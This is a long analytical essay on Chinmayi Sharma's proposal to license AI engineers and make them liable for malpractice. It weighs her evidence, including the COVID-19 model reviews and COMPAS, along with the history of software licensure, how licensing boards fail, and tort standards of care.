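# "AI's Hippocratic Oath": Licensing and Malpractice Liability for AI Engineers

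## Sharma's proposal and her case for regulating engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, proposes turning AI engineering into a licensed profession like medicine, a process she calls professionalization. The title refers to the ancient physicians' pledge, popularly shortened to "do no harm". Under her proposal, anyone who builds AI for commercial use would need a license, which the profession's licensing board could suspend or revoke. Applicants would have to complete a set education and prove their competence. The board, with both practitioners and lay members, would write binding technical and ethical standards and discipline engineers who broke them. People harmed by substandard work could also sue the individual engineer for malpractice.

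Sharma first published the idea on 12 December 2023 in *Setting a Higher Bar*, an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The month before, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Sharma read the episode as a sign that voluntary self-government fails once safety makes a company lose its lead. A draft of the full article was in circulation by 25 March 2024, when the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted its abstract in a blog post, *Licensing AI Engineers*. The Washington University Law Review published the final text in March 2025, in volume 102, starting at page 1101. In the published abstract, Sharma asks engineers to agree on ethical standards as well as the technical ones she had asked for in the draft, and adds that a professional culture can reduce ethical errors.

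Sharma's argument uses three concepts from American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, and a jury may find even a common industry practice careless. Under products liability, manufacturers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defective products. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts judge it against customary care, meaning the profession's accepted practices as described by expert witnesses. In her Lawfare essay, Sharma gives the example of a patient whose broken thigh heals with one leg shorter than the other. A jury cannot infer malpractice from the shorter leg alone and must hear from physicians about whether the treatment followed accepted practice.

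### Harm begins in engineering decisions

An engineer who builds a machine-learning model decides whether AI suits the problem at all, which data to train on, how to label the data, how large to make the network, what to test and how much error to tolerate. Sharma argues that each of these choices can introduce harm, that users further down the line can rarely see the choices, let alone reverse them, and that safeguards a company adds to a finished model often fail. She concludes that the law should regulate engineers' work while they are still doing it.

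Sharma sorts engineers' mistakes into two kinds. One kind is technical errors, which make a system less accurate. For example, an engineer might train a house-price model on sales in Seattle and then offer it to buyers in Oaxaca. A competent colleague would spot that error at once.

Ethical errors make a system less legitimate, even when it works as designed. Sharma's best example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A high score meant roughly the same odds of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Yet among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score. Better engineering could not have fixed this disparity, because the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates.

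Some invented figures show why. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups are equal on both measures, but their false alarm rates differ. In the first group, the tool flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who would not reoffend. Someone has to choose which of these measures to leave unequal, and Sharma argues that engineers are making that choice now, mostly without training for it.

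Sharma admits that the line between technical and ethical errors is blurry. A wrong label in the training data may be a slip, or it may be a contested judgment about how to classify someone's gender. But the distinction matters to her scheme because she expects exams, standards and discipline to catch technical errors, and a culture of social responsibility to reduce ethical ones. The cultural part is more speculative. A standard can require an engineer to measure both kinds of unfairness and to record which one she tolerated and why, but it is much harder to see what would entitle a board of engineers to judge which choice was right. Sharma does not want engineers to settle such questions alone, and would train them to bring in outside experts.

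### The COVID-19 tools

The article opens with Sharma's most concrete evidence of bad engineering, the hundreds of tools that developers produced in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Her verdict on them is "Useless at best, harmful at worst," based chiefly on two reviews of the research literature.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined models that analyze chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 passed a further check on the quality of their methods and documentation. None of the 61 presented a model with potential clinical use. The faults were often elementary. They judged 54 of the papers to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 47 had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training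 data. Some used children as the control group for COVID-19 patients, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. One paper reported an independent test on a dataset that included its training data.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed a wider range of models and updated their review as the literature grew. The first update, which ran to 7 April 2020, covered 66 models from 51 studies. The reviewers rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none. The final version, from July 2022, covered 731 models or validations of models. Of the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare, 545 had a high risk of bias and 29 had a low risk.

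Sharma's account of these reviews is broadly right but imprecise in places. She writes that no tool was ready for real patients, but notes in a footnote that Wynants and colleagues eventually found five that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. (Adequate prediction in a study does not by itself show that a tool is ready for clinical use.) In the same footnote, she calls all 731 entries AI systems, though Wynants and colleagues included simple rule-based scores as well as deep learning. She also writes that Roberts and colleagues "tested" 62 models, but they assessed 62 studies (61 in the preprint, 62 in the published version) and did not run any models.

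The reviews are still good evidence that there were basic mistakes throughout this literature, of a kind that training and a checklist could prevent. They are weaker evidence for Sharma's claim that the engineers "hurt real people", since neither review measured what happened to patients. As evidence that such tools were used, she cites one system whose makers reported 1,300 screenings a day across sixteen hospitals.

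These errors also fit awkwardly with Sharma's remedy, because the reviewers were reading research papers and preprints, and she would exempt academic research from licensing, just as a physician who studies a treatment in a laboratory is not practicing medicine. Many of the people who made the errors might never have needed a license. It would have mattered when somebody sold a tool to a hospital.

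### Why the market, the courts and regulators fall short

Most of the first part of Sharma's article explains why she does not expect customers, judges, or government agencies to succeed in punishing careless engineering, despite the great damage she attributes to it.

Sharma argues that companies earn more from speed than from care. Several large firms had similar technology before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but held it back over worries about false answers and bigotry. Once ChatGPT was out, they could no longer wait. The same thing had already happened with facial recognition. Google built a tool that could identify strangers by their faces and decided it was too dangerous to release. Clearview AI released one anyway, and its founder, who had no real background in AI engineering, had worked from free code and published research papers. Sharma concludes that the public's safety depends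 on the least careful firm. The case is also one of her better arguments for a license, because the founder would presumably have failed the exam. But since he could build the tool from freely available material, enforcement would have to reach well beyond the big laboratories.

Buyers cannot correct the problem, because they cannot tell a good system from a bad one. Economists call this asymmetric information, and it is a standard justification for licensing doctors. Even experts struggle to judge these systems. Researchers studying an accurate model for predicting death from pneumonia found that it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because doctors gave them earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that trusted the model might have sent such patients home. The researchers noticed the flaw only because they had built the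 model to be partly transparent, which most models are not.

Sharma then lists the obstacles that face a person who sues an AI company:

- **Standing.** A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury. Subtle manipulation, a loss of privacy or a biased score may not count, even when the total harm across society is large.
- **Causation.** The plaintiff must connect the injury to something the defendant did wrong, which is hard when nobody can say exactly how the model reached its output.
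- **Section 230.** This US law shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. Sharma thinks it may also protect some AI output, particularly where a system repeats memorized text or attributes its words to a third party.

The point about standing is the weakest of these, because the constitutional rule she describes binds federal courts, while state courts, which hear most tort cases, can apply their own. Causation is a harder problem, and malpractice plaintiffs would face it too, although Sharma expects mandatory records of design decisions to help. Whether a malpractice claim would avoid Section 230 is a separate dispute.

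That leaves regulators, whom Sharma considers too slow, too short of expertise and too close to the industry. As an example of slowness, she cites European Union and United States rules that attached duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. She objects that harmful systems can fall below the threshold, and that developers will learn to get the same abilities from less computation. On expertise, she notes that about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia in 2011, and that by 2021 more than twice as many did. Government cannot match industry's salaries or equipment. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, and cites OpenAI's boast of a "key victory" after European negotiators dropped many of the restrictions they had planned for the AI Act.

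Her list of weaknesses omits how easily the American computing threshold could be undone. It came from an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, two months before the article appeared. A licensing statute would at least be harder to repeal.

Sharma argues that regulation and litigation are "insufficient on their own", but she describes both as vital to a full solution and gives regulation a supporting role. Her own scheme relies on both, since it needs a statute to create the license, public money to run the board and courts to hear the malpractice suits.

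Sharma writes that engineers "either do not know how to, or are told not to" build better systems. Licensing directly addresses those who do not know how. When engineers are told not to, the employer causes the harm, and by her own account of the market, it has every reason to keep giving the same orders. Sharma answers that executives rely on engineers to tell them what is feasible and how long it will take, so a profession with binding standards could push back. Her case for targeting engineers depends on this claim, but her account of markets, courts and agencies does not establish it.

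### Licensing people, companies or models

When American politicians discussed AI licenses in 2023, they usually meant licensing companies or models rather than engineers. In September of that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This is model-level regulation, in which the rules apply to an AI system or the company that develops it. Parts of the industry liked the approach, and Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency that May.

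Sharma thinks this enthusiasm should make people suspicious. Compliance costs weigh less on a firm with a large legal department than on a start-up, so a license for companies or products protects the firms that already dominate. It also means that an engineer who wants to build advanced systems has to work for a license holder. A personal license moves with the engineer, and Sharma argued in the Lawfare essay that licensed engineers could leave a large company, found a competitor and show investors their credentials.

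The contrast is real, but Sharma overstates it. Personal licenses also restrict entry, because they limit how many people may do the work. Sharma says that AI engineers are scarce. If the law made qualified ones scarcer, the richest companies would be best placed to hire them, and high salaries could shut out a start-up just as paperwork might have.

Unlike an engineer's license, a model license can also make permission to release a system depend on how that system performs in tests, whoever built it. An agency can withdraw a model license if the system proves dangerous, whereas revoking an engineer's license leaves the product on the market. A legislature could adopt both kinds of license, and Sharma's remark that regulation has a supporting role is compatible with that.

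### How new the idea is

Sharma calls professionalization a "wholly overlooked solution" and presents it as new. Schneier introduced her draft by observing that the debate over professionalizing software engineers is decades old. He wrote that he could see the appeal, but that the idea had never seemed feasible to him and he was not sure it was feasible now.

The article's footnotes also cite related ideas. Other scholars had suggested revocable licenses for AI products. The legal scholar Bryan Choi argued in 2020 for treating software developers as professionals in malpractice suits, though he doubts that the same standard suits AI. A 2020 survey of AI principles from around the world, by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, found a shared belief that the conduct of individual professionals shapes the ethics of what they build.

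So "wholly overlooked" is too strong. Sharma's contribution is to combine a compulsory license specifically for AI engineers with enforceable standards, a disciplinary board and personal liability. She wants these institutions in place before anyone starts work, whereas Choi wanted courts to change how they judge developers after something has gone wrong. She also sees the field's immaturity, which made Choi cautious, as a reason to start building them.

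Sharma proposes licensing and malpractice liability, though the word "oath" in her title may suggest a promise, which is usually voluntary. Several people have proposed a voluntary oath for AI, including the surgeon Dana Suskind in TIME in 2025. An engineer who breaks such an oath may lose some reputation but keeps the right to work. The field already has voluntary guidance, including the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

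Sharma has little faith in promises that carry no penalties. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Meta signed only days after releasing its open model Llama 2. In her proposal, the oath expresses an ideal of conduct and the license makes the standards enforceable, because an engineer who falls far enough short of them can no longer legally build AI for sale.

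## The licensing board, its standards and its discipline

According to Sharma, most professions developed in the same order. Universities began teaching similar courses, graduates formed associations that wrote codes of conduct, and finally the law let the profession decide who could practice. AI engineering has begun the first step. Many leading universities offer AI degrees with overlapping courses, but very few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these subjects compulsory and have the profession accredit the degrees.

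### How the board would work

States license most American professionals, including doctors. Sharma wants a single federal board for AI engineers because AI products cross state lines easily. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Congress would set the board's powers and membership.

The board's first job would be to define AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model counts and thinks that configuring one probably does. She leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the model would count. She wants the board to write the definition because one in a statute would be hard to change, and the work reserved to a profession changes over time. For example, nurse practitioners now do work that only physicians used to do. The AI board might likewise create several grades of license or let unlicensed people do some tasks.

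Next, the board and the professional associations would write standards. Sharma's model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, in which the American Psychiatric Association lists the symptoms and other criteria for each diagnosis. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, proposing criteria, testing them in the field and taking public comments. The association has revised the manual many times since. Sharma finds the existing guidance for AI engineers "threadbare" in comparison.

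The manual is an odd model because it helps psychiatrists recognize disorders, while AI engineers need to know how to build something. A building code would be a closer match. Sharma faults regulators for being slow, but six years is also slow for AI, given that ChatGPT is only four years old. To keep up, a board would probably have to issue short, provisional standards for particular uses and revise them often.

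Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, for example by failing to check training data for privacy violations. The board would investigate and take serious cases to a formal hearing, with a right of appeal. Penalties could include censure, fines, compulsory training, limits on the kind of work the engineer may do, and suspension or loss of the license. A complainant would not need to show the concrete personal injury that federal courts require.

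There is some evidence that the penalties matter. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had no detectable effect on how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers resolved moral dilemmas at work. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a meta-analysis of professional codes, which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference. Codes reduced unethical behavior only where organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This supports Sharma's demand for enforcement, although a board has much less control over a company's culture.

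### The seal

In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. In Sharma's account, the lead civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer managing that part of the walkway would catch any mistake. That engineer did not, and the lead engineer later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work.

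The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed. Licensed engineers approve a final design by marking it with a personal seal, and the committee held that the engineer whose seal is on the design is responsible for every structural element in it.

Sharma would apply this rule to AI. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The board would then not have to determine who on a large team caused a problem. Mittelstadt observes that investigators can rarely trace a problem to one person or one action.

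The meaning of the signature is less clear, because nobody can calculate how a large model will respond to every request in the way that a structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam. The signer could honestly certify that colleagues had checked the data, run the required tests and dealt with the results. That is useful, but it falls well short of certifying that the system is safe.

The seal also raises the question of how many people need a license. John Knight and Nancy Leveson point out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that when a construction design needs state approval, only the person who authorizes it must have a license, however many others worked on it. Sharma wants everyone who builds commercial AI to have one. Requiring one licensed signatory per product would be much cheaper and would still put a name on each release. But most of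 the people making design decisions would then not be required to have any training, and an employer would need to find only one engineer willing to sign.

### What the license would not cover

Sharma would exempt open-source communities and research laboratories, reasoning that neither builds systems "for public consumption". This could exempt the builders of some of the most powerful models. If a company trains a model and uses it only for its own research, the people who built it might not need a license, even if their mistakes could harm people outside the company.

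The board could close this gap by counting all model training at a commercial company as practice, but then an intern would need a license to train a tiny model for an experiment. To exempt the intern, the board would need some measure of how dangerous a model might be, and Sharma has rejected the most convenient one, the computing power used in training.

The open-source exemption also fits badly with one of Sharma's examples. She imagines the profession prohibiting the open release of highly capable models, so that Meta could not make its engineers release one. Unlicensed volunteers could still release an equally capable model. A company that sold a product based on it would need licensed engineers, but those engineers would have had no part in the original design decisions.

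AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, so it is also unclear whose skill the license would certify. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) discusses this problem across licensed professions. The law still requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, but AI increasingly produces part of the work the engineer approves, and licensing rules do not specify what the credential then certifies. Lovén adds that the scarcity of licenses may keep prices high even when the work itself has become cheap.

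Lovén suggests three replacements for the traditional license:

- **A narrower credential**, which would certify someone to use a specific AI-assisted workflow. Pilots already need a rating for particular types of aircraft as well as a general certificate.
- **A credential that carries strict liability**, meaning that the holder would pay for harm from any AI-produced work they signed, whether or not they had been careless.
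- **An audit of the workflow**, which would certify the process instead of the person.

These are brief proposals in an opinion article, and nobody has tested them on AI engineers. They still help to show which parts of Sharma's scheme would work if engineering were automated. The seal would still work, because a person can take responsibility for a system without having written any of it. An entrance exam would have to change, because checking an AI's work is a different skill from doing the work. Strict liability would be much harsher than the malpractice rule Sharma prefers, which protects engineers who follow accepted practice.

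### Whether AI is enough like medicine

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks medical ethics will not transfer easily to AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies owe their duties to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, as well as licensing boards and malpractice law to punish doctors who fall short.

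The last of these differences supports Sharma's proposal, because she wants to introduce boards and malpractice suits. Mittelstadt was criticizing voluntary principles, and he too recommends licensing developers, perhaps beginning with developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he warns that attention to individual ethics can distract from companies' failings.

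The lack of a patient need not rule out professional standards for AI engineers either. Accountancy is a better comparison than medicine. The company being audited pays the accountant, but the public relies on the result, and Sharma describes how successive financial crises pushed accountants toward standards that protect investors. AI engineers are in a similar position, although the people an AI system affects may have conflicting interests, while investors agree that they want accurate accounts.

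To the objection that AI engineering lacks settled standards, Sharma replies that no profession has complete ones. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and accountants had to improvise when cryptocurrency appeared. The profession could still prohibit the worst practices, and she thinks creating a license would push it to work out the rest. Supporters of licensing software engineers had made the same argument years earlier. One wrote in Communications of the ACM that licensing "forces us to define, codify, and organize our field".

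This reply works well for technical errors. A board can forbid testing a model on its own training data, one of the faults Roberts and colleagues found in the COVID-19 literature, without a complete science of AI. The reply works less well for choices between competing values. Mittelstadt argues that words such as "fairness" hide real political disagreement, and a license would not resolve it.

### The software engineering license

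In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license people who write software, as Hadley recounts in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022). The state wanted help with the exams from two professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. In June 2000 it withdrew from the two societies' joint committee on the profession, which it thought had become too focused on licensing. According to the ACM's statement in *Communications of the ACM*, people would take a license as an assurance that its holder could build reliable software, and the field was too immature to give that assurance.

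Knight and Leveson led a task force that studied licensing for the ACM in 2001 and unanimously rejected it. Some of the task force's reasons applied only to the existing license for professional engineers. Applicants had to pass a general exam that covered subjects such as fluid mechanics, and engineers working on a product sold nationwide might have needed a license in every state. A federal board with its own AI exam would avoid both problems.

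Other objections would still apply. Examiners typically took three years to update a test. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective grading. The task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could measure skill with safety-critical software. The task force also could not say who would need a license, since a large project involves designers, programmers, testers and managers. Sharma leaves much the same question to her board.

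The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of the state licensing boards, introduced a national software exam in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it over five sittings when NCEES announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. IEEE-USA InSight attributed the low turnout partly to the general engineering exam, which many competent software engineers had not studied for.

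Most software engineers also had no legal need for a license. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for a company, according to Knight and Leveson, though *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* counts fourteen states without such an "industrial exemption". William Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, reports that industry defended the exemption by arguing that the public was safe without licenses as long as firms took responsibility for their engineers' work and were liable for their negligence. Sharma's case for targeting the individual engineer depends on rejecting that argument.

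The exemption is one reason so many American engineers are unlicensed. In 2001, according to Knight and Leveson, about 40% of civil engineers had a license, the highest share in any field, compared with only 10% of electrical engineers. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports 537,991 resident licensees in 2025. The true number is probably lower, because about 174,000 of them come from twelve boards that reported a single figure without separating residents from out-of-state engineers.

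Sharma writes that "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical" already follows the approach she recommends, but that is mostly untrue of electrical engineers. Hadley concludes that this history is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. It is weak evidence about a compulsory license, though, because few people will take a difficult exam they do not need. The exemption for company employees matters more, because companies employ most of the engineers Sharma wants to regulate. An AI licensing law with the same exemption would miss nearly all of them.

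### How boards protect their members

A board can also fail even after it gains legal powers. Sharma worries about professional protectionism, in which a profession uses licensing to limit competition or shield its members from discipline. She accepts that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to restrict entry to the profession, that medical boards lack the staff to monitor physicians, and that many people consider professional discipline "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated".

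More detailed evidence appeared around the time her article was published, in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) by Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Allensworth visited board meetings and spent hundreds of hours interviewing board members and applicants. She found that boards protected insiders from competition and overlooked unethical behavior. Many of the book's examples come from Tennessee. According to a Publishers Weekly review, a hair braider there accumulated thousands of dollars in fines and endured frequent raids. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the state's medical board suspended a doctor who had sold controlled drugs from his home and committed fraud, but later reinstated his license. The nursing board chose not to discipline a nurse who had prescribed one patient enough controlled drugs for 51 pills a day.

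Allensworth and Gallagher offer a partial explanation in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (2025). Members of the accused person's own profession, rather than a judge or jury, have the final say in professional discipline, and in professions other than law they have no experience in regulation or adjudication. Board members also believe that any disciplinary measure can seriously damage a colleague's career, and Allensworth agrees in *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from the book published by Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession.

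These cases do not show how often boards fail, and Sharma cites scholars who warn against judging all licensing by its worst cases. Allensworth herself accepts licensing for dangerous work that requires professional judgment, such as medicine. But her explanation of the boards' failures would also apply to an AI board, because AI engineers would be judging people they had worked with or might want to work for.

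### Whether Sharma's safeguards would work

Sharma proposes several protections. The board could have equal numbers of practicing engineers and people from outside the profession, including some with a strong interest in enforcement. It would be well funded and hold open proceedings. Congress could also give enforcement to a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

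A board split equally between engineers and outsiders would be a large change from current practice. On the boards that license engineers and surveyors, NCEES counts 97 public members out of 582, or about one in six. Even with half the seats, the outsiders would depend on the engineers to explain the technology. Sharma complains that a few rich companies control most of the expertise in AI, and many of the board's engineers would presumably come from those companies. These engineers might protect their employers as well as their colleagues.

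Separate enforcement looks like the best of Sharma's safeguards, because it would take the final decision away from the accused engineer's peers. But it would also give up much of the self-government she values, and the FTC would have to find the technical experts she says government cannot hire.

All of these protections rely on a government that Sharma describes as vulnerable to capture by the AI industry. Congress would have to fund the board every year, and officials would have to choose independent members and enforce the rules. Her complaint that officials know too little has less force here, because appointing and funding a board takes less expertise than writing technical rules. But her complaint about lobbying applies just as much, because companies that can weaken an AI law can also lobby for a small budget and friendly appointments.

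Sharma's last safeguard is antitrust law, which prohibits businesses from conspiring against competitors. She relies on *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about a state board run by practicing dentists. Federal antitrust law does not normally apply to a state's own policies, but the court held that a board run by members of the profession it regulates shares this immunity only if it carries out a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it.

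That rule concerns the immunity of states, and Sharma wants a federal board. Federal agencies have stronger protection. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not subject to antitrust liability because it was part of the federal government. A federal licensing board would probably be immune for the same reason, whether or not anyone supervised it. Congress could prevent this by writing antitrust liability into the statute that creates the board. Otherwise, by choosing a federal board for consistency, Sharma would probably lose the protection that the dental case provides against state boards.

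## Malpractice liability for individual engineers

A licensing board can stop engineers from working, but it does not compensate the people they have already harmed. Sharma would let those people sue the engineers for malpractice. She expects the threat of a suit to make engineers more careful, and the special rules of malpractice to protect careful engineers from juries.

### How a claim would run

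A plaintiff would have to prove that the engineer owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the profession's accepted practices, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. Proving the breach normally takes expert witnesses, unless anyone could recognize the mistake. Choi (2024) adds in *AI Malpractice* that many states will not hear a malpractice claim until a member of the profession has certified that it has merit.

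Legally, accepted practice includes minority schools of thought, as long as responsible members of the profession support them. Sharma gives the example of an engineer who believes that generative models should only quote identifiable sources word for word. Building a model that way would not be malpractice, even though most of her colleagues would disagree with her. It would be malpractice, however, to use data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz.

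The people an AI system harms have often never dealt with the engineer who built it. Courts once held that a professional owed a duty only to her own clients, and in 1879 the Supreme Court warned of "absurd consequences" if outsiders could sue. Later courts relaxed the rule, first for physical injuries and then for some financial losses. Part of the rule survives, although Sharma writes that courts eventually abandoned it entirely. New York, for example, still requires something close to a contract before an outsider can sue an accountant over a financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty model would therefore have a much easier case than a loan applicant rejected by one.

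Professionals also cannot use a contract to escape malpractice liability. This would matter a great deal for AI, because users routinely accept terms of service that limit what they can claim from the company. Malpractice would remove liability waivers more clearly than any other obstacle to AI lawsuits that Sharma describes.

### One failure under four standards

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The company trained it on patients from one city, where most people having a heart attack complained of chest pain. A hospital in another city buys the model. The hospital's patients are older and more of them have diabetes, so heart attacks there are more likely to occur without chest pain. The model gives low priority to a diabetic woman with nausea. She waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

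The engineer who approved the model had tested it on 1,000 heart attack patients from the first city, and it had missed 30. If she had tested it on 1,000 from the second city, it would have missed 120. Choi mentions a similar failure, in which a medical system moves from a well-resourced hospital to a poorer one.

Under reasonable care, a jury could weigh the cost of a second test against the danger and find the engineer careless, whatever her colleagues do. Under customary care, the outcome depends on whether accepted practice included the test. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether she was careless. In a products liability case, the patient would sue the company and argue that the model was defective, usually by showing that a safer design was feasible or that the company should have warned the hospital.

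The table shows how three versions of the case might end, assuming that the patient can prove causation.

| What the engineer did | Reasonable care | Customary care | Strict liability | Products liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a local test that most of the profession runs | Probably liable | Liable | Liable | Company probably liable |
| Skipped a local test that most of the profession also skips | Possibly liable | Not liable | Liable | Company probably liable |
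| Ran the test and fixed the problems it revealed, but the model still missed this patient | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Company probably not liable |

She could still lose on causation. In a malpractice case, she would have to show that a local test would have led the company to correct the model, that the corrected model would have given her higher priority, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage. Strict liability would remove some of these steps, but she would still have to show that the model's ranking caused the harm.

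### When the whole profession is careless

A customary-care standard is worst for the patient when most engineers skip testing on data from a new source. That is a realistic possibility, since most of the COVID-19 imaging studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed had skipped it. If commercial developers worked the same way, an expert witness could truthfully testify that an engineer who skipped the test had followed normal practice. Malpractice law would then not hold the engineer liable for one of the errors that Sharma cites to argue for malpractice liability.

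Outside the professions, American courts do not usually accept common practice as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

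Courts treat doctors differently because some patients die even with good treatment, and jurors may blame the doctor anyway. According to Sharma, juries used to disregard even unanimous expert testimony. She also cites research finding that malpractice litigation separates valid claims from frivolous ones fairly well, and that its mistakes usually favor the doctor. This would reassure engineers, but it also means that some injured patients lose cases they should win. Choi acknowledges another danger, a "conspiracy of silence" in which bad practitioners escape liability because the profession protects its members.

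Sharma's best answer is the licensing board. If its standards required a local test, an engineer could not defend herself by saying that everyone skips it. The licensing statute would need to state that courts should treat the board's standards as accepted practice. But an industry-dominated board could write weak standards, and engineers who met them would be safe in court as well as before the board. Sharma describes something similar in medicine, where legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statutes and patients then could not challenge them as substandard.

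Congress could reduce this risk by treating a breach of the board's standards as proof of malpractice without treating compliance as a complete defense. Engineers would lose some of the protection Sharma promises them, but a jury could consider whether an engineer should have taken a precaution that the profession had neglected.

### Whether the threat of a suit improves work

Sharma calls malpractice liability "a potent incentive to be socially responsible" and argues that the threat alone can lead a profession to develop standards. Her historical example is American medicine, where a wave of lawsuits in the mid-1800s pushed doctors to seek licensing laws and longer training. But medical science advanced quickly later that century, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the lawsuits. She also cites an estimate that a European AI liability regime would add €54.8 billion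 to the European economy, but the estimate does not concern malpractice suits against individual engineers.

Modern medicine provides better evidence, most of it discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review in JAMA, examines whether care was better where doctors faced a greater risk of liability. The studies it covered measured that risk in several ways, including changes in state law, numbers of claims and insurance premiums. Across 37 studies, Mello and colleagues found no evidence that liability risk was associated with avoidable hospitalizations or readmissions. Twelve studies looked at other measures, such as patient satisfaction and whether doctors followed recommended procedures. Seven found no association, and five found a significant association in some of their analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that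 greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that combining such different measures of risk may have hidden a real effect. Doctors also tend to understand the law incompletely and do not respond to actual differences in their exposure to liability. And because a hospital that injures many patients will attract many claims, claims and poor care can rise together even if lawsuits do some good.

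Research on the content of the legal standard is more encouraging for Sharma. Many states once judged doctors by local custom and later switched to a national standard, which raised expectations in some places and lowered them in others. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena used hospital discharge records to study differences in how states defined negligence. They found evidence that care may improve when the law expects more of doctors, but no evidence that it gets worse when the law expects less. In their 2014 working paper, they also studied reforms such as caps on damages and estimated that the liability system played "at most a modest role" in improving care.

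These findings suggest that a clear and demanding standard matters more than the size of the payment. For AI, the board's standards therefore seem more valuable than the lawsuits, although the lawsuits might give engineers another reason to read the standards.

The medical evidence is limited in an important way, because studies of damage caps or insurance premiums compare doctors who face more liability with doctors who face less, and all of them can be sued. AI engineers would go from almost no practical risk of a personal suit to a real one. The first lawsuits might change their behavior more than an increase in premiums changes a surgeon's, which is a reason for some hope, but nobody has measured the effect.

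### Records and insurance

Sharma's argument about records is stronger. Doctors have to write consultation notes, and she would similarly require engineers to document their design decisions. In the triage case, the records might show that a colleague had proposed a local test and that the engineer had rejected it to meet a deadline. The patient could then identify the mistake without explaining everything that happened inside the model. She could not learn from the records what a corrected model would have done, but she could ask an expert to retrain the model and find out. A legislature could require these records without creating malpractice liability, and they would be just as useful in a suit against the company.

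Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals often do for doctors. Without insurance, few engineers could afford to compensate a badly injured patient. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, notes that some software companies were already buying professional malpractice insurance. AI would be harder to insure than medicine, though, because a faulty model, unlike a surgeon, can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

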